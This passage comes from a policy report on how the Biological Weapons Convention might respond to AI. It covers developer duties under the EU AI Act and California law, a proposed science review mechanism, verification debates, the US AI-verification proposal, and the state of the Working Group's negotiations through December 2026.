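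As a modest next step, the paper proposes that States and specialists first clarify what the term covers, then discuss the subject in the Working Group's sessions on science and technology, where they could exchange good practice. It also suggests the UN's working group on digital security as another forum, but that group's mandate ran only to 2025. The paper does not propose a new treaty or binding standards. Few States have any measures to compare, so it is reasonable to start by exchanging practice, but this would not by itself make any laboratory safer.

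### Frontier AI and the duties of its developers

UNIDIR's brief of 5 February 2026, with speakers from the EU AI Office, the Future of Life Institute, Concordia AI and the University of Cambridge, turned to the developers of frontier models. According to UNIDIR's written summary, the discussion followed a "problem–pathway format", moving from particular challenges for the Convention to practical ways of meeting them. The summary does not attribute positions to individual speakers, so the themes below are UNIDIR's description of the session and not recommendations that any speaker or State has endorsed.

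The first theme was risk-based governance, in which duties grow with the harm a system could do. A model that can troubleshoot advanced virology would need more testing than one that sorts invoices. Anticipatory oversight means acting before the harm occurs, for instance by deciding in advance which test results should delay a release. Acting early matters most for open models because nobody can recall them once they are released.

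UNIDIR paired both ideas with the aim of preserving peaceful uses of biotechnology and supporting Article X. Strict controls could leave scientists in countries without large AI companies waiting for permission to use tools that others already have. Governments in those countries have good reason to ask who would set the risk levels. A scheme they see as a way of withholding technology would have little chance of being adopted by a body that decides by consensus.

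Some of these ideas are already law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Its preamble lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as systemic risks, including the risk that a model makes weapons easier to develop. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". This includes the risk of a model giving expert-level help to create or release a biological weapon, if the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage.

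California enacted two more AI laws in September 2026, described in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). They set criteria for independent verification organisations and create a register of AI auditors, due by 2029. They may make outside checks more reliable but add no duty specific to biology.

The AI Act and SB 53 both target general-purpose models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and SB 53's threshold is 10^26. Most biological design tools don't fit that description, so neither law is likely to cover the open-source tools that RAND rated most concerning. The main legal check on those tools comes when someone orders DNA designed with them.

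## What the Convention could do: scientific advice, verification and practical tools

California and the EU can set duties for AI developers on their own, but other gaps require States parties to act together. The Convention has no standing body to advise them on new technology and no system for checking compliance. The Working Group has been negotiating remedies for both since 2023.

### A science and technology review mechanism

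The Convention already requires review conferences to take new science into account, and for some years States parties also held annual expert meetings on it. Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021), in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, cite several problems with those meetings: States parties fixed the topics for five years at a time, non-specialists did too much of the talking, and specific questions from governments went unanswered. With topics fixed for that long, an agenda set in 2021 could easily have left out chatbots.

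For the UNIDIR study, Revill and two colleagues reviewed 20 advisory bodies in other fields, interviewed 19 experts and surveyed the 183 States that then belonged to the Convention. Of the 42 States that replied, 39 wanted a systematic review of science. The researchers warn that the replies are not statistically representative. States that answered a survey about a review mechanism were also probably more in favour of one than those that did not.

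The respondents disagreed about who should take part. Twenty-three wanted limited participation and 12 wanted some form of open participation. The study set out three models:

- a limited body, in which a small number of experts do the work
- an open-ended body, in which every State party can take part
- a hybrid of the two.

A small group can get through technical material and write a usable report, but a State with nobody on it may distrust the result. An open meeting lets everyone take part but can easily turn into another negotiation. Revill and colleagues suggested that States parties explore combining the models. The Working Group's draft now does so, with a Review Group for broad participation and a smaller Reporting Committee, whose experts would act as individuals, not government representatives.

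The details are still provisional. On the text as CBW Events described it in August 2026, a question about AI might travel like this:

1. States parties raise it in the Review Group. They might ask, for example, whether design tools can now produce toxins that existing export controls would miss.
2. The Reporting Committee examines the evidence. If the subject needs specialists, a temporary working group can study it for a fixed period.
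3. The Review Group reports to States parties every year, and the review conference receives a compilation of five years' work.
4. States parties decide what to do, if anything. The advice does not bind them, and if they decide by consensus, one objection is enough to stop a response.

The annual report was a compromise reached in August. Some delegations had wanted only the five-yearly review conference to consider the reports, which would be very slow for AI.

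### The Trieste simulation

The 2024 exercise in Trieste came closest to testing this design. The InterAcademy Partnership had first simulated the open-ended body at an invitation-only online meeting in November 2023, to narrow down the questions. It then simulated the expert committee at a smaller meeting on 27 and 28 February 2024. The organisers invited 38 participants from 32 countries, plus 20 online observers. After three briefings and a general discussion, the participants split into two groups, which both considered how AI could help or harm biotechnology, international cooperation and security.

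The mock body considered language models and biological design tools highly relevant to the Convention. It singled out AI-enabled protein design as having "immediate relevance", because a method for making protein drugs could also produce toxic proteins. It suggested that a temporary working group of experts in virology, microbiology, biochemistry and AI study the subject. Participants also proposed a primer for diplomats on what AI tools can do and what it takes to turn a digital design into a physical product. They noted that nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI.

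The exercise showed that scientists from very different countries could agree on a sensible account of AI in two days. But their task was much easier than a real committee's would be, because they did not try to write recommendations and no government had to accept what they wrote. A real committee would face pressure over the sentences that might lead to new controls or spending.

Some of the findings also became outdated quickly. The participants listed protein design tools' inability to scale up to more complex systems, such as viruses, as a limitation. Nineteen months later, scientists reported working bacteriophages built from AI-designed genomes. If reports came only every five years, the old finding could have gone uncorrected for years.

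### What the chemical weapons body offers as a model

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the equivalent treaty for chemical weapons, already has a Scientific Advisory Board. Its 25 members serve in a personal capacity for rotating terms, with an informal balance of regions and genders. Speakers at UNIDIR's August 2026 discussion of the subject thought this helped keep the board independent and legitimate. They also agreed that a body for the Convention should be strictly advisory.

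Delegations have accepted the principle that experts serve as individuals, but in August they had still not settled what to do about an expert who hides a conflict of interest, or where the new bodies would need consensus. Hidden conflicts could come up often with AI, because many of the people who know most about the leading models work for the companies that sell them. The Working Group's Chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, set the question of consensus aside because delegations were so far apart. If experts had to agree on every line, one member could keep an unwelcome finding about AI out of a report. Speakers at UNIDIR's event suggested recording dissenting views openly in the report, which seems much better than producing a bland text that everyone can sign.

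The OPCW's board also has the support of a whole organisation. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the Chair circulated that October, would raise the Implementation Support Unit's staff from four to seven. Those seven would serve the science mechanism, a parallel mechanism for international cooperation, several databases and a training programme. The draft's general measures on science are even softer, since they mostly "encourage" States parties to watch "emerging and converging technologies" and do not mention AI by name.

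### Verification: what to check, and why

States parties have tried to agree on verification before. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) recounts that government experts assessed 21 possible measures between 1991 and 1993 and concluded that combinations of them would strengthen the Convention. Negotiators then held 24 sessions on a binding protocol between 1995 and 2001. Their last working text still had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets, which mark disputed wording. When the chair offered a compromise, the United States rejected it as ineffective. The US government was also concerned about protecting biodefence secrets, and American drug companies were concerned about protecting commercial secrets.

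Some States parties still want such a protocol. Revill and colleagues doubt that it is the right aim, because the politics and the technology have changed since 2001. They propose a less ambitious package. Experts would re-examine verification methods, including newer ones such as microbial forensics (tracing where a microbe came from) and open-source data. States parties would also write clear procedures for raising a suspicion with one another and for taking an allegation to the Security Council. Good evidence is of little use if nobody has agreed where to take it. The Convention would also get more staff and a science review mechanism.

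In the traditional model of verification, used in the Chemical Weapons Convention, States declare their facilities and inspectors visit to check them. This model suits biology less well because a small sample of an organism can grow into a large quantity and most of the equipment is dual use. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes approaches based on lists of pathogens and inspections of facilities as "increasingly inadequate". AI makes the problem with lists worse because design tools can produce new toxins that are not yet on any list.

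In a November 2024 briefing for UNIDIR, Revill accepted that the traditional model could increase confidence in compliance, but argued that other models might address States' concerns better and cost less. The best model depends on its purpose. Settling accusations requires investigators who can travel at short notice, while routine reassurance requires regular declarations and somebody to compare them. Neither kind of system would be likely to find a small group using AI in a rented laboratory, because finding such groups is mainly a job for national police.

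States parties had not settled that purpose. In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, Revill (2024) called the Working Group's three days of talks in December 2023 constructive and credited them with getting past the impasse left by the failed protocol. But Revill also saw a gap between what is technically possible and what States will accept. UNIDIR's other report from late 2024 described many States as still in the "early stages of conceptual thinking", so UNIDIR asked the report's four experts basic questions about what verification means, what it is for and what States want to verify.

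The October 2025 draft would leave those questions to a new working group, open to all States parties. The group would consider inspections and remote methods, compulsory declarations, ways of investigating allegations, and whether the Convention needs its own organisation. It could propose legally binding measures, and would have to adopt its report by consensus. States parties would therefore need to reach consensus at least twice, once to start the talks and again to finish them. The report would be for the review conference after next, expected in 2032, and States parties may not consider the results before then unless they call a special conference.

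### The US proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention, "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise, because the United States had rejected the protocol in 2001. Several commentators, including Revill, responded cautiously and offered broad ideas for how AI might help.

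The most detailed criticism is in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a veteran of 29 years of the Convention's meetings. The passage on biological weapons took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the US government published no paper to explain it. Delegates heard more on 15 December 2025, at a lunchtime event in Geneva with Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for arms control. DiNanno listed several uses for AI:

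- helping States fill in their confidence-building forms
- flagging worrying research
- monitoring supply chains
- detecting and investigating attacks
- screening orders for synthetic DNA.

DiNanno said only that AI could "possibly" support verification later, and the closing passage on verification did not mention AI. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided questions about how to establish that such a system worked.

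The author was sceptical from the start, but the main criticism is sound. Everything on DiNanno's list could be useful, but nearly all of it would help governments carry out the Convention at home. The list leaves out what data the system would use, who would run it and what would happen after it flagged a country. In August 2026 the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding" in the draft's text on verification, so its change of position on verification looks partial at best.

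### Where AI could help, according to SIPRI

In *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI paper published in March, Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) look for more modest uses. Software could help laboratory inspectors reconcile inventories, access logs and equipment records kept in different systems by flagging entries that don't match. A closed government model could help export control officials sort licence applications, although false data fed in by an outsider might distort its results.

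The case for using AI is clearest for the reports that States parties submit as confidence-building measures. Of 189 States parties, 60 submitted a report every year from 2020, 76 did so in some years and 53 not at all. Thirty-five had never submitted one by mid-2025. Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps less to political resistance than to a lack of staff and continuity. A language model could extract relevant facts from scanned documents, flag a laboratory that was listed on last year's form but is missing from this year's, and draft a text for an official to check. Nobody had yet used AI for these reports when the paper came out.

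Such help would mostly benefit honest governments with too few officials. A State with a secret programme could use the same software to produce a consistent but false report. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about distributed ledgers, which are shared records that reveal tampering but can't show whether a document was complete to begin with.

They are much more doubtful about using AI for verification. In theory, it could search satellite images, scientific papers and past declarations for anomalies, but those sources are incomplete and easy to misread, and peaceful research often looks just like prohibited work. A model trained on small or unchecked datasets may misrepresent what a laboratory is doing. Many datasets are also private, so an accused State might be unable to examine the evidence against it.

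Smith and colleagues want human oversight, with officials responsible for every judgement and able to explain it, but the Convention has no body that could receive an AI system's finding, hear the accused State's objections and decide what to do. If an American model flagged a Russian laboratory, or a Chinese model flagged an American one, the two governments would probably just argue about the model. Countries without the computing power to run such a system would have to trust somebody else's.

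### The tools presented in August 2026

UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit devoted the second of their two August discussions to tools that exist or are in development, including RAND's index of design tools. The others, as UNIDIR describes them, have quite different purposes.

The World Health Organization's Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool is a self-assessment that gives a government or institution a risk score and a list of priorities. It could help a health ministry that doesn't know where its rules are weak. But it relies on honest answers, so it cannot show that a State is complying.

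VERTIC, a verification organisation, and King's College London borrowed acquisition path analysis from nuclear safeguards. They mapped the routes that hypothetical weapons programmes would take from obtaining an agent to turning it into a weapon. For each route they identified "observables", signs that monitoring might pick up, then tested whether the existing confidence-building measures would capture them and found important gaps. Of all the tools, this one does most to answer UNIDIR's question about what to verify, because it links each proposed measure to something a State would have to do. AI could widen the gaps, since design work on a computer leaves little for an outsider to observe.

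Researchers at two universities in Hamburg are using AI to monitor industrial production, in a project called VERIBIO. Their model looks for changes in the "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain, which might mean that someone has replaced it with one that makes a harmful agent. The researchers want to avoid exposing the company's confidential process, which was one of American industry's fears in 2001. The work is at an early stage. An alarm could presumably have an innocent cause, so someone would still have to investigate it.

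IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, offers DNA suppliers two tools, the Common Mechanism and the Global DNA Synthesis Map. Together they give suppliers an open-source basis for screening orders and cover more than 50 regulatory frameworks. They could be particularly useful to small companies that sell only domestically and are unlikely to be covered by American market rules, but suppliers that don't want to screen can ignore them.

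A State can use any of these tools without another's consent, so the consensus rule barely affects them. The rule would matter if States parties wanted to make a tool compulsory or fund it from the Convention's budget. The tools also cover different parts of the problem, which fits Khotcholava's argument that AI is only one of the threats the Convention must address.

### Where the negotiations stand

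The Chair had hoped to finish in December 2025, but the Working Group closed that month's session without adopting a final report, as described in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The annual Meeting of States Parties that followed lasted one day instead of three because Russia blocked its agenda. The Working Group then scheduled three more one-week sessions for 2026.

At the second of these, from 17 to 21 August, delegations worked through a draft that marked text agreed in formal session in green and text agreed only in informal talks in yellow. On the first morning a delegation objected to turning the first yellow paragraph green, and others followed. Meyer ended the day early and told delegates to go home and "think about if they want to be serious". Later in the week, small groups settled the reporting schedule for the science mechanism and almost all the points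 that the new verification group would discuss.

By the end, 93.5% of the text was green or yellow, according to figures CBW Events took from the Implementation Support Unit. Agreement is further off than this figure suggests, because the remaining text includes some of the hardest disputes and even the agreed paragraphs are still provisional. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. The United States was also alone on some points, including wording on fair geographical representation in choosing scientific experts.

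Trade is probably the most difficult subject. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and materials, while exporters want to keep the final say. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as still deeply contested after the August session. The dispute affects scientific advice because delegations treat the science and cooperation mechanisms as a pair, and have arranged the two texts to mirror each other. A disagreement over export licences could therefore hold up a committee on AI that almost every delegation supports. But the link also gives countries that care more about cooperation a reason to accept the science mechanism, so separating the two might not help.

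Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder about using the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. The Protocol could provide a basis for investigating alleged attacks and for related scientific advice, but it bans only the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of Article X.

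The Working Group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 with a video message from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that Guterres pointed to the lack of a permanent scientific body, a cooperation mechanism and any way to verify compliance. He also said that AI and other advances make it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons. The evidence for this is stronger for trained users than for beginners. When the session opened, the Working Group had until 11 December to adopt its final report. Even if the group adopts it, the report contains only recommendations, which the 2027 review conference would still have to accept.
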